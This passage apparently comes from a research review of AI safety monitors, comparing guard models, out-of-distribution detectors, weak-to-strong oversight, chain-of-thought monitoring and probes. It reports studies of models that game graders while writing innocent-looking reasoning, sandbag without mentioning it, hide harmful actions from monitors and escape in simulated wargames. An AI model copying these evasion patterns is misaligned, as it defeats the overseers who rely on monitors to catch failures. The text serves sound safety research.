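| Familiar failures | 86.6% | 90.8% | 92.6% | 83.9% | 87.8% | 88.6% |
| Jailbreaks | 27.4% | 46.3% | 49.5% | 12.4% | 26.5% | 32.0% |
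| Missing tools | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Hidden tool use | 0.0% | 2.8% | 3.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Scheming | 14.4% | 37.1% | 42.0% | 35.8% | 19.1% | 24.8% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 35.8% | 49.9% | 50.6% | 40.6% | 44.8% | 55.7% |
| Controlling replies | 72.0% | 82.7% | 84.7% | 60.8% | 77.5% | 86.3% |
| Average of the seven unseen kinds | 21.4% | 31.3% | 32.9% | 21.5% | 24.0% | 28.5% |

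Unlike Feng and colleagues' own averages, the bottom row leaves out the familiar failures.

Larger models did better on jailbreaks, sycophancy and controlling replies in both families. Most of Gemma's improvement came between 2 and 9 billion parameters, and tripling the size from there added only 1.6 points to the average across unseen kinds of failure. For scheming, recall nearly tripled from the smallest Gemma model to the largest, but the smallest Qwen model caught more than either of the larger Qwen models.

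On missing tools and insecure code, every model did worse than random flagging, which would catch 1% of failures at this threshold. The guard models flagged these failures less often than ordinary safe conversations. Feng and colleagues give the example of a guard model that treats function calls as safe in general because the only function calls in its training data were successful and labelled safe. Training a larger model on the same examples gives it no evidence that function calls can be unsafe.

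### Adding a detector of unfamiliar text

A guard model estimates whether a conversation is harmful, while an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector estimates whether the conversation is unlike the training data. The detector might therefore catch a failure that the guard model wrongly classifies as safe. Feng and colleagues tested several such detectors, and two of them clearly improved average recall.

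One is the perplexity detector. For a conversation with tokens x₁ to xₙ, perplexity is usually defined as

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σⱼ log p(xⱼ | x₁, …, xⱼ₋₁) ),

where p is the probability that a language model fine-tuned on safe training conversations gave to the token that actually came next. Like a mean probe's score, this is an average over tokens, so a short anomaly hardly changes it. Suppose the model gives each token in a 500-token conversation a probability of 0.5, so that the perplexity is 2. If ten tokens have a probability of only 0.001, perplexity rises to about 2.3. If 200 tokens have a probability of 0.1, it rises to 3.8. This fits the results, since flattery runs through a whole sycophantic reply, while a lie about a failed tool may take up only a few words.

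The other detector measures how far the guard model's activations are from those on safe training conversations. Let z be the activation vector at the last token in the final hidden layer, and let μ and Σ be the mean and covariance of such vectors over the safe training data. The Mahalanobis distance is

D(x) = √( (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ) ).

The inverse covariance matrix Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to changes in directions where the activations varied little in training. For example, suppose the activations vary independently along two directions, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.1. A one-unit change adds 0.25 to the squared distance in the first direction and 100 in the second.

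To combine a detector with the guard model, Feng and colleagues added the scores:

S_combined(x) = S_guard(x) + λ S_OOD(x).

They chose the largest weight λ that didn't reduce recall on familiar failures at a 1% false positive rate. When they used both detectors, S_OOD was the average of the two normalised scores. They didn't use any unseen failures to choose λ, so the test remained fair.

On Gemma 2 9B, adding both detectors raised average recall on the unseen kinds from 31.3% to 39.2%. Recall on jailbreaks rose the most, from 46.3% to 70.0%. Adding only the Mahalanobis detector worked better on the hardest kinds, but the combined monitor still caught only 8.5% of hidden tool use and 1.8% of insecure code.

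When Feng and colleagues plotted the activations of the largest Qwen guard model, familiar conversations fell mostly along a line from safe to unsafe. Sycophantic and controlling replies lay near the same line, so distance added little to the guard model's own score. Tool and code failures lay further away and had the largest relative gains, but they started near zero. On that model, recall on insecure code rose from 0% to 3.2%.

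Nearly all the gain on Gemma 2 9B disappeared when the activations came from the pretrained model instead of the fine-tuned guard model, or when they were averaged over tokens instead of taken from the last token.

### A small combination against a large guard model

Feng and colleagues report that the best combination built on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model matches or beats a guard model about 20 times larger. When familiar failures are included, the small combination averages 36.7% and the large guard model alone averages 36.0%. On the seven unseen kinds of failure, the small combination averages 29.9% and the large model 28.5%.

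This narrow lead depends on the results for scheming, which the small guard model combined with OOD detection caught 43.3% of the time and the large guard model caught 24.8% of the time. Much of that gap does not come from OOD detection, since the small guard model caught 35.8% by itself. The large guard model did better on controlling replies, by 86.3% to 74.2%, and slightly better on sycophancy.

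The result doesn't hold for Gemma. The 2-billion-parameter model with both detectors averaged 27.4% on the unseen kinds, below the 32.9% of the 27-billion-parameter guard model alone. Adding the detectors to the largest Gemma model raised its average only to 33.3%. Feng and colleagues suspect that they trained this model poorly, because they used the same settings for every size. The rule for choosing λ may also have limited the gain, because λ has to be tiny if almost any weight on the detector makes the guard model miss more familiar failures.

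A stricter threshold also removes most of the benefit. At a 0.5% false positive rate on familiar traffic, the best combination on Gemma 2 9B led the guard model by 2.3 points, compared with 6.9 points at 1%. However, the detectors need little computation. The Mahalanobis distance reuses activations the guard model has already computed, and the perplexity detector requires one more model of the same size. The small Qwen combination therefore uses about a tenth as much compute as the 32-billion-parameter guard model.

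### False alarms on harmless conversations

Those recall figures account for false positives only on familiar traffic, where an OOD detector has little to flag. The guard model alone flagged none of the 500 harmless Swahili conversations. Adding the perplexity detector raised the share flagged to 10.9%, while adding the Mahalanobis detector on Gemma 2 9B instead raised it to 98.4%.

Even a small amount of such traffic would cancel the improvement. If 1% of a service's benign conversations resembled the Swahili set, the Mahalanobis combination's overall false positive rate would be

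0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 98.4% ≈ 2.0%.

A developer willing to accept 2% could instead lower the guard model's threshold. The model's average recall, including on familiar failures, would then be 44.1%, almost the same as the combination's 44.8%.

False alarms on the Swahili set fell to 7.6% after the researchers added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the detector's training data. Average recall stayed at 44.8%. So few examples can have a large effect because the inverse covariance punishes only directions that the data barely cover. Suppose the new conversations all differ from N old ones by the same amount d, in a direction with variance σ². Adding k of them raises the variance to roughly σ² + (k/N)d², so a similar conversation now adds

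d² / (σ² + (k/N)d²)

to the squared distance, which can't exceed N/k. With σ = 1, d = 100, N = 40,000 and k = 20, the contribution falls from 10,000 to about 1,700.

Feng and colleagues conclude that developers can easily remove harmless anomalies in this way. That is plausible when the anomaly is a language, because developers can recognise and sample it. But 7.6% is far above the 1% target, and every new type of harmless traffic needs its own examples. Until someone collects them, the monitor may flag nearly all traffic of that type.

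### Novelty as the wrong target

More data can't fix the mismatch between detecting novelty and detecting failures. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, made this argument about monitors for image classifiers. Let f be the classifier and Ω(x) the correct answer for input x. The inputs that f handles correctly are

D_f = { x : f(x) = Ω(x) },

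which they call the model's scope. A useful monitor should flag inputs outside this set. An OOD detector flags inputs outside the training distribution, which is a different set. Some unfamiliar inputs get correct answers, and some familiar ones get wrong answers.

To find out how much this matters, the researchers simulated a perfect OOD detector by giving it the true origin of every image. They tested it with two networks on each of 27 shifted datasets. When the shift consisted of objects from new classes, the perfect detector typically still missed more than 7% of the networks' errors, and all the missed errors were on familiar images. With blurred, brightened or deliberately manipulated images, it missed more errors and rejected many correct answers. Six real monitors ranked differently on detecting OOD images than on detecting errors.

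The same objection applies to guard models. The one built on Gemma 2 9B misses 9.2% of familiar failures. A perfect novelty detector would catch none of these, because they come from the training distribution. Such a detector would also flag every harmless conversation in a new language. Guérin and colleagues recommend evaluating monitors on the errors they catch rather than the novel inputs they detect, and *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) adopts the same distinction for automated aircraft landing.

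Novelty detectors can fail even at detecting novel inputs. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that training a classifier doesn't require it to represent differences that don't matter for its labels. They trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to detect pictures of dogs by Mahalanobis distance. The AUROC was 0.537, barely above chance, because the network's features for cats and dogs overlapped heavily. A guard model whose training never required it to distinguish true reports about a tool from false ones may likewise give both nearly the same activations.

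Perplexity has a related weakness, which Li and colleagues illustrate with single numbers. Suppose familiar values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and unusual values one with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar values finds −2 and +2 equally improbable. But the ratio of the unusual density to the familiar one is

exp(2x − 2),

which is about 7.4 at +2 and 0.002 at −2. Improbable inputs are not necessarily likely to come from the unusual source, and detecting that source requires some knowledge of what it looks like.

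These errors fall slowly as models get larger. Li and colleagues compared 12 image models by training a linear classifier on both familiar and unfamiliar images, which estimates the best that any detector could do with a model's features. On a difficult set of unfamiliar images, the classifier had more than 5% error even with the largest model's features. Practical detectors did noticeably worse than this estimate at every model size, largely because they have to be built without knowing in advance which features will matter.

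A monitor could instead try to predict the guard model's mistakes. *CorrectGuard* (2026) describes models trained to do this and tests them on datasets held out of training. Methods that show a language model examples of past judgments were 10 to 26 percentage points more accurate than always trusting the guard model. Two of the three methods improved accuracy on 11 of the 13 held-out datasets. The gains were generally smaller for more accurate guard models. Predicting mistakes is the right target, but it requires labelled mistakes to learn from, so the monitor may still miss kinds that the labels don't cover.

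### Ensembles and instruction-tuned models

Disagreement between several models is another possible sign of unfamiliar input. Feng and colleagues trained five guard models on the same data and took the highest of their five scores:

S_ensemble(x) = maxᵢ Sᵢ(x).

Average recall on the unseen kinds of failure fell slightly with Gemma 2 9B, from 31.3% to 29.5%, and rose slightly with Qwen2.5 7B, from 24.0% to 25.8%. Feng and colleagues found that the five models' scores were highly correlated, so the ensemble behaved much like a single model. Taking the maximum of the five scores also raises the scores of safe conversations, and therefore the threshold. Recall improves only if the models disagree more about unseen failures than about safe conversations, but these models had all learned much the same rule.

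More training data can make an ensemble of models worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs. The models disagree where the data leave the right label uncertain, and Li and colleagues note that this uncertainty shrinks as familiar data accumulate. In the limit of infinite data, the models all agree, even on inputs unlike anything in the training set.

The instruction-tuned 9-billion-parameter model that caught some hidden tool use was the only one of six sizes to catch anything. Feng and colleagues asked each model to rate how well a conversation complied with a list of principles, and the other five caught no failures, even of familiar kinds. Those five may still have been able to recognise harm, because if a model gives its worst possible rating to more than 1% of safe conversations, no threshold can catch anything while keeping the false positive rate at 1%. Feng and colleagues did see very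 poor ratings for some safe conversations, so these zeros are stronger evidence about the rating scale than about the effect of size.

### Broader training data

Production guard models are trained on many more kinds of failure than the models in this experiment. To test whether breadth alone helps with unseen kinds, Feng and colleagues added some of the held-out sets to the training data. They trained seven guard models, each with one additional kind, and another seven, each with all the kinds except one.

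Comparing the second group with the original guard model would not isolate the effect of breadth, because some kinds of failure resemble each other. A model trained on hidden tool use might catch lies about missing tools because both involve tools. The researchers therefore compared two figures for each kind. The union is the share of conversations of that kind caught by at least one of the six models trained with a single other kind. The all-but-one figure is the recall of the one model trained with all six other kinds together. Since a similar kind can raise both figures, the difference between them better reflects the effect of training with all six together.

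| Kind of failure (Gemma 2 9B) | Original training | Union | All-but-one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 68.6% | 61.2% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 23.5% | 40.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 58.4% | 81.6% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.8% | 58.2% |
| Controlling replies | 82.7% | 90.7% | 88.5% |

Training on everything together clearly beat the union for hidden tool use and scheming. For the other kinds of failure, it did about the same or worse. Feng and colleagues conclude that broader training helps in some cases but not reliably.

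One likely reason is that results on a new kind of failure improve only if the other kinds teach the model a rule that applies to it. Scheming and hidden tool use both involve an assistant secretly acting against the user, a pattern found in several of the other sets. But the flaw in insecure code may be a single unsafe database query, and none of the other kinds teaches a model to look for that.

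The comparison probably understates the value of breadth. Each of the six models in the union has a 1% false positive rate, so together they may flag up to 6% of familiar safe conversations, while the all-but-one model flags only 1%.

Broader training data also improved recall more than larger models did. The next table gives average recall on the seven unseen kinds of failure. Each average in the last column comes from seven models, each trained on six of these kinds and tested on the remaining one.

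| Model | Guard model | With both detectors | With broader training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2B | 21.4% | 27.4% | 36.7% |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 31.3% | 39.2% | 51.8% |
| Gemma 2, 27B | 32.9% | 33.3% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 21.5% | 29.9% | 32.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 24.0% | 31.7% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 32B | 28.5% | 37.0% | 41.9% |

In both families, the smallest model with broader data did at least as well as the largest with the original data. The difference was greatest for scheming, where the smallest Qwen model reached 81.8% with broader data and the largest reached 24.8% without it. A data limit therefore caused most of the large model's misses, at least by the benchmark's own measure.

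Size still helped with broader data, sometimes on failures where it had made no difference before. With the original data, each of the three Gemma models caught less than 1% of lies about missing tools. With broader data, they caught 8.0%, 30.7% and 33.6%, from smallest to largest. On insecure code, they caught 0.3%, 1.9% and 10.2%. The Qwen models did not improve steadily with size on missing tools, and the largest caught only 0.5% of hidden tool use.

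All the gains on tool failures need a further check, because they may come partly from a shortcut. The added sets contain only failures, and the safe training conversations come from prompts that don't involve tools, so a guard model could learn to treat any conversation with tools as suspicious. This would raise recall on the benchmark without adding false alarms, because the benchmark has no safe conversations with tools. The models can't be relying on the shortcut completely, or they would have caught nearly all the failures in the other tool set.

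### Other comparisons of guard model size

In *UniGuard*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) tested whether guard models cope with unfamiliar formats, such as user-written policies or logs of an agent's actions. They started from Qwen3Guard, a published family of guard models trained on ordinary prompts and replies. They rewrote each of 1,000 safety cases as a conversation, a log from one agent and a log from several, then trained the model to represent different versions of the same case similarly. The table gives F1 scores, which combine recall with the share of flagged cases that are unsafe.

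| Model | Agent logs (ATBench) | Web-agent policies (PolicyGuardBench) | User-written policies (DynaBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 0.6B | 9.8 | 4.3 | 56.7 |
| Original, 4B | 8.3 | 8.0 | 70.4 |
| Retrained, 0.6B | 66.4 | 64.8 | 74.9 |
| Retrained, 4B | 67.1 | 65.8 | 74.7 |
| Retrained, 8B | 66.8 | 65.8 | 75.0 |

Retraining raised the small model's scores by 18 to 61 points. Increasing the model's size from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters afterwards added at most about one point. The improvement depended on the training objective as well as the data. Without the part of the objective that aligns different versions of a case, the small model scored only 42.6 on agent logs. F1 also doesn't show the false positive rate, and a monitor that flagged everything would score 66.7 on a test with equal numbers of safe and unsafe cases. The scores on the first two tests are therefore weak evidence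 of good coverage, though they clearly show that size made little difference.

Other comparisons disagree about size. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for judging the reasoning and answers of models that think at length, found that larger guard models consistently did better within the same family. It also found that one 8-billion-parameter guard model beat another with the same base model, possibly because it had more training data. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, found that the smaller model was more accurate overall in two families. In Llama Guard 3, the smaller model also wrongly flagged 36% of benign prompts, against 3% for the larger one, so the comparison reflects the choice of threshold as well as size. In ShieldGemma, the false positive rates were close (about 6% and 4%), but the two models scored about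 the same on 145 prompts written for the study (27.6% for the smaller and 29.7% for the larger).

Another way to use a larger monitor is to prompt a general model. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) found that six such models, including GPT-4, scored better overall than five specialised products. Some of those products recognised the style of known jailbreaks but missed plainly worded harmful requests. A successor study, *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), tested 33 systems, with more mixed results. The best specialised systems matched the best general models at detecting harmful content, while general models had higher median detection on three of four jailbreak datasets.

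Waibl and colleagues also found that more capable models in a family didn't reliably detect more, although newer or larger ones raised fewer false alarms. This is compatible with average recall rising on MOOD, where every guard model has the same false positive rate on familiar traffic. If a larger model raises fewer false alarms at its default setting, the developer can lower its threshold and catch more failures at the same false positive rate as a smaller model.

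## Weaker models monitoring stronger ones, and evidence a monitor cannot see

A prompted monitor has no labelled examples to learn a shortcut from, but it still misses failures. It may be too weak to understand what the monitored model is doing, or the text it reads may not contain the evidence.

Developers often monitor a model with a less capable one, which is called weak-to-strong monitoring. A small model costs less to run, and a developer may have more reason to trust an older, weaker model than a new one. Weak-to-strong generalisation, despite its similar name, is a training method in which a weak model labels examples for a strong one.

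### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied how people could train models more capable than themselves, using a small model in place of the human supervisor. They fine-tuned the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and then fine-tuned a large model on those labels, including the mistakes. They also fine-tuned the large model on correct labels to get a performance ceiling for comparison.

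They scored the result by the performance gap recovered (PGR), which *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) writes as

PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak).

Suppose the small model is 60% accurate, and the large model is 75% accurate when trained on the small model's labels and 90% accurate when trained on correct labels. The PGR is then (75 − 60)/(90 − 60) = 0.5. The remaining 15-point gap is a data limit caused by the faulty labels.

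Using models from the GPT-4 family, Burns and colleagues found that large models nearly always outperformed their supervisors. On 22 language tasks, the largest models often recovered more than half of the gap. Adding a training term that rewards confidence in the model's own predictions raised the median share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80% when the smallest model supervised the largest. But large models usually recovered only about 10% on the task closest to monitoring, predicting which of two chatbot responses people would prefer.

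In these experiments, larger students copied fewer of their supervisor's mistakes, although they had more capacity to copy them. But a student that fitted unlimited weak labels perfectly would reproduce every mistake and have a PGR of zero. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds on the student's error and traces the main limits to the weak model and the training objective. These results matter to a developer who uses a small model to label data for a large guard model, but they don't show whether a small model alone can catch a large one's failures.

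### Whether a monitor can follow the work

A monitor has to follow a proof, program or plan to judge whether it is sound, and a strong model can produce work that a weaker one can't follow. In that case, the limit is capacity, and more examples of good and bad proofs would do little to help a monitor that can't do the mathematics.

Checking an answer can be easier than finding it, which is the usual argument for using weaker models to monitor stronger ones. For example, finding the prime factors of a large number is hard, but anyone can multiply them to check the answer. This advantage depends on the type of mistake. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) points out that some false claims break the rules of arithmetic or contradict a cited source, while others take about as much expertise to detect as to avoid.

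Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, measured how error detection depends on both the model that solves a problem and the model that checks the solution. Fifteen language models, ranging from a 2-billion-parameter model to GPT-4o, solved problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning. Each model then checked solutions from all 15 without seeing the correct answers.

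Stronger models' mistakes were much harder to catch. Qwen2.5 72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions from Llama 3.1 8B, but only 17% of those from Qwen3 32B. Qwen3 32B has fewer parameters than the checker, so parameter counts are a poor measure of the capability gap. Zhou and colleagues found that weak models often contradict themselves, while a strong model may overlook a case early and then reason consistently from there.

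The drop from 68% to 17% may overstate how much harder the errors were to distinguish from correct work. The checkers gave yes-or-no verdicts, with no fixed false positive rate, and they also accepted more of the correct solutions from strong models. Some of the drop may have occurred because the checkers were more lenient towards well-written work.

The benefit of a more capable checker depended on the problem's difficulty. Zhou and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct solutions accepted and the share of wrong ones rejected, so guessing scores 50%. On problems of medium difficulty, balanced accuracy rose steadily with the checker's own ability to solve problems. On hard problems, it levelled off at about 65% in mathematics and barely rose in the other two subjects.

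Capacity may still have mattered at these plateaus. A mathematics problem and a proposed solution contain everything needed to check the answer, so an ideal checker would make no mistakes. The evidence limit is therefore zero, and the errors must come from the checkers' abilities or from prompts that used those abilities badly. In 39.1% of the cases where checkers wrongly rejected a correct solution in the "hard" group, their reasoning contained a mistake in solving the problem.

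The solutions contained honest errors, though, and many failures that monitors look for don't take that much expertise to detect. A monitor needs little technical skill to notice that an assistant emailed a user's data to a stranger.

### Oversight and the capability gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, modelled oversight as a game between an overseer and the model it oversees. They rated players on the Elo scale used in chess. If the overseer's rating is E_over and the other model's is E_model, then

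P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_model − E_over)/400)).

These ratings apply only to one role in one game. For general ability g, the researchers used each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard. They proposed that the game rating E depends on g in three stages:

- E = E₁ if g ≤ g₁,
- E = E₁ + α(g − g₁) if g₁ < g < g₂,
- E = E₂ if g ≥ g₂.

A model below g₁ is too weak to play the game properly, and one above g₂ plays as well as the game allows. Extra ability helps only between g₁ and g₂, where α sets how much it helps. If this is right, a larger monitor can fail to improve on a smaller one because it is still too weak or because the task is already easy for it. All three stages appeared in a simple counting game.

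The effect of a capability gap therefore depends on the slope α for the monitored model. Suppose the overseer and the monitored model are evenly matched when their general abilities are equal, and the monitored model then gains 400 points of general ability. The overseer's chance of winning falls to 9% with a slope of 1 and to 24% with a slope of 0.5, and it stays at 50% with a slope of zero.

Engels and colleagues estimated the slopes in four games. The last column below gives the estimated chance that oversight succeeds if the target model starts 400 points ahead of the overseer.

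| Game | Overseer's task | Overseer's rating as ability grows | Other side's rating as ability grows | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify the one hidden killer among the players | Rises faster | Rises | 13.5% |
| Debate | Choose the right answer after hearing two debaters | Rises | Flat | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malfunction in a program | Rises slightly | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
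| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping | Rises | Mostly flat | 9.4% |

The success rates are extrapolated from the fitted lines and assume the best number of intermediate steps, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. The Debate figure looks good only because a judge who guesses is right half the time.

More capable models won Backdoor Code more often because they more often wrote a hidden malfunction that worked. Among the malfunctions that worked, those written by more capable models were no more likely to deceive the overseer. The steep slope for Backdoor Code therefore doesn't show that it is the worst case for a weak monitor, though it seems to be.

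The games don't show whether an overseer lost because of limited capacity or missing evidence. The villagers in Mafia can't see who the killer is, and the judge in a debate about an article can't read the article, so even an ideal overseer would lose some of these games. In Backdoor Code, the overseer sees the whole program apart from its comments, so its losses reflect capacity more clearly. Win rates also don't convert directly into recall at a fixed false positive rate.

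### The lowest error rate an input allows

A small example shows why capacity can't make up for missing evidence. A coding agent ends every job with either "All tests pass" or "All tests pass, log attached". The monitor sees only this message. The table shows the messages from 100 jobs in which the tests passed and 100 in which they failed.

| Message | True reports | False reports |
|---|---|---|
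| Log attached | 80 | 10 |
| No log | 20 | 90 |

The best rule is to flag every message without a log. It catches 90 false reports, misses 10 and flags 20 true ones, so it makes 30 errors in 200 cases, or 15%. A larger monitor can't do better, because a true report without a log is word for word the same as a false one.

The general formula uses the total variation distance, which measures how far two distributions differ. With P₊ and P₋ as the probabilities of each message x for true and false reports, the distance is

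TV = ½ Σₓ |P₊(x) − P₋(x)|.

If both kinds of report are equally common, no classifier can have an error rate below

(1 − TV)/2.

In the example, TV is ½(0.7 + 0.7) = 0.7, which again gives 15%.

Requiring a low false positive rate makes the evidence limit far more severe. To flag only 1% of true reports, the monitor can flag just one in 20 of the messages without a log, chosen at random. It then catches 4.5% of the false reports and misses the other 95.5%, which is the evidence limit in the earlier accounting.

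If the monitor can also see the program and its tests, which together determine whether the tests pass, the evidence limit falls to zero. A weak monitor may still be unable to work out the result, and its misses are then due to a capacity limit. A stronger monitor, more reasoning or a tool that runs the tests could all help. In weak-to-strong monitoring, the evidence is often present but hard to interpret.

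Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, apply similar reasoning to monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. Let X be the prompt, Z the written reasoning, and Y the property the monitor looks for, such as whether the model's code cheats on its tests. Let δ be the accuracy that an ideal monitor gains from reading Z as well as X. They prove that

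0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 I(Y; Z | X)).

The mutual information I(Y; Z | X) measures how much the reasoning reduces uncertainty about Y when the prompt is already known. If it is 0.02 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), reading the reasoning can add at most 20 percentage points of accuracy, and a real monitor may gain much less. If cheating and honest reasoning look exactly alike, the mutual information is zero and the monitor gains nothing.

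Anwar and colleagues divide a real monitor's shortfall from the ideal one into two parts: errors in predicting the model's output from its reasoning, and errors in judging that output. They call the first part the "information gap", but it doesn't come from missing evidence, because the ideal monitor has the same input. A monitor can reduce this gap by learning how the monitored model behaves. More capacity or computing time can reduce the errors of judgment, which the researchers expect to be the larger part for current models.

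### Reasoning that leaves out the evidence

In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) compared monitors of different sizes on reasoning that often hid the evidence. They trained models on mathematics problems with a loophole. In one version, the prompt contained the correct answer disguised as a problem number, and in the other, the grader accepted any negative number. The models learned to exploit the loopholes while writing reasoning that looked ordinary.

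The researchers then prompted Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters to detect the cheating. Larger monitors did better against all eight cheating models, but the 72-billion-parameter monitor was not much better than the 14-billion-parameter one. The monitors also did worse as the cheating models became stronger. Most of the cheating models were far smaller than the largest monitor, so not all the failures can be due to a weaker model monitoring a stronger one.

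Missing evidence better explains many of these failures. Some models solved the problem normally and then put a minus sign in front of the final answer, so their reasoning was almost indistinguishable from honest work. In another test, the researchers disguised the leaked answer as a calculation, such as by writing 12 as 3 × 3 + 3. The cheating model then had to work through the calculation in its reasoning, and the 72-billion-parameter monitor could catch it. The same monitor, with the same capacity, failed when the model could copy the answer directly and so left less evidence in its reasoning.

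Wang, Joshi and colleagues got new evidence by cutting off the model's reasoning at several points, making it answer immediately, and recording how often the answer earned the reward. An honest model usually needs most of its reasoning to earn the reward, while a cheating one can earn it early. For a 3-billion-parameter model that exploited leaked answers in mathematics, this test reached an F1 score near 1.0, against about 0.7 for the 72-billion-parameter monitor. On programming problems, the test scored about 0.6 and a 32-billion-parameter monitor scored below 0.1.

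This comparison changes both the evidence and the method of judging it, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the evidence. The test also needs access to the reward function. It sets its threshold from the model's behaviour before training, so the threshold would be too high if the model was already cheating then.

A developer can check how much a model's reasoning reveals before choosing a monitor. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) measures this by prompting a language model to rate whether a person could follow the reasoning and whether it contains everything they would need to reach the same answer. If the reasoning is hard to follow, the developer needs a more capable monitor, but if it is incomplete, they need another source of evidence. Several leading models scored well on both measures on difficult benchmarks.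 The ratings describe ordinary behaviour, and a model trying to mislead its monitor might behave differently.

When a model states the problem openly in its reasoning, a small monitor may be enough to catch it. In *Thinking Out Loud* (Coffey, Odoi and colleagues, 2026), a 2-billion-parameter monitor read the private reasoning of models, including one with 235 billion parameters, that were instructed to hide a transmission fault while selling a used car. The monitor's warnings made buyers walk away more often, but weaker buyers often failed to act on them and accepted bad deals. The researchers checked a sample of the warnings by hand, which can show how many were false alarms but not how much deception the monitor missed.

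### Probes after the removal of textual evidence

Probes read activations, so in principle they could detect something a model never writes down. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, tested this for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), sycophancy and bias. Text such as a system prompt or the model's reasoning can reveal these behaviours directly. Filtering out the revealing tokens lowered the probes' AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

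They also trained models to show a behaviour without mentioning it. The next table compares probe results on these models with those on unfiltered text.

| Behaviour | AUROC with unfiltered text | AUROC on models that never mention the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Sandbagging | 0.89 | 0.51 |

For sandbagging, the probe did little better than chance, so much of its earlier success seems to have come from picking up on text about sandbagging. A monitor that reads the transcript could use the same text, so a good result on unfiltered data is weak evidence that a probe can detect more than a text monitor can.

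The models trained to stay silent about their behaviour provide a stricter test than filtering, because filtering discards only the activations at the tokens of a revealing system prompt, and later activations may still carry information from it. But the training may also change how a model represents the behaviour, so the text may not be the only difference between the two columns.

The drop in AUROC doesn't show which of the three limits caused it. A ceiling test, which trains a linear probe on the silent models, would help. If the probe still failed, the next step would be to try a larger probe or a different layer.

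Results also vary by model in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). Deception probes gave high scores to one model that underperformed on purpose. They scored another such model no higher when it underperformed than when a password restored its full ability.

### Hints computed from the transcript

A monitor may also have the evidence and fail to use it. *Back to Basics* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) tested whether hints from conventional software analysis help weak monitors use the evidence they have. The monitored agent, Claude Opus 4.6, did an ordinary system-administration task while secretly doing something harmful. The test used 1,037 transcripts of this behavior, with the agent's reasoning removed, and 620 benign transcripts.

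Six cheaper models served as monitors. Each one first read the whole transcript and selected at least ten important steps, then gave a suspicion score based only on those steps. The researchers added three kinds of hint:

- links between distant steps, for example when the agent writes a file and runs it much later,
- matches from security scanners, such as exposed passwords or changes to a firewall,
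- actions that the user's task did not authorise.

GPT-4.1 mini turned the task description into a list of permitted operations, and a program compared each action with the list to find unauthorised ones.

Software computes the hints from the transcript and task description, which the monitor already has, so they add no evidence about the case. An ideal monitor would gain nothing from them. If the hints improve a monitor's performance, they must do some of its work for it or help it use abilities it already had.

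With the hints, AUROC rose for all six monitors, by up to 0.21 for the weakest and up to 0.07 for the stronger ones. Recall at a 5% false positive rate rose for five of the six, by up to 19 percentage points for the weakest and up to 8 for the stronger ones. The best monitor, Qwen3.6 Flash, caught 51.8% of the harmful transcripts. The hints added less than 20% to the text the monitors had to read.

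The researchers had Claude Opus 5 classify 1,200 of the failures that monitors made without hints. In 621, the monitor never noticed the harmful action. In 273, it described the action but accepted a harmless explanation, and in 272 it recognised the problem but gave too low a score. The other 34 were partial detections. Hints corrected between 21% and 32% of each kind. Unnoticed actions made up a much smaller share of the failures that remained with hints, most of which were errors of judgment.

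Ben-Levi and colleagues then kept the hints and replaced the model at one stage at a time. The results below cover 200 harmful and 200 benign transcripts.

| Model that selects steps | Model that scores them | AUROC | Recall at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 mini | 0.68 | 18% |
| Qwen3.6 Flash | GPT-4.1 mini | 0.71 | 31% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Qwen3.6 Flash | 0.79 | 46% |
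| Qwen3.6 Flash | Qwen3.6 Flash | 0.81 | 51% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | GPT-4.1 mini | 0.68 | 21% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-5.4 mini | 0.80 | 35% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | GPT-5.4 mini | 0.81 | 43% |

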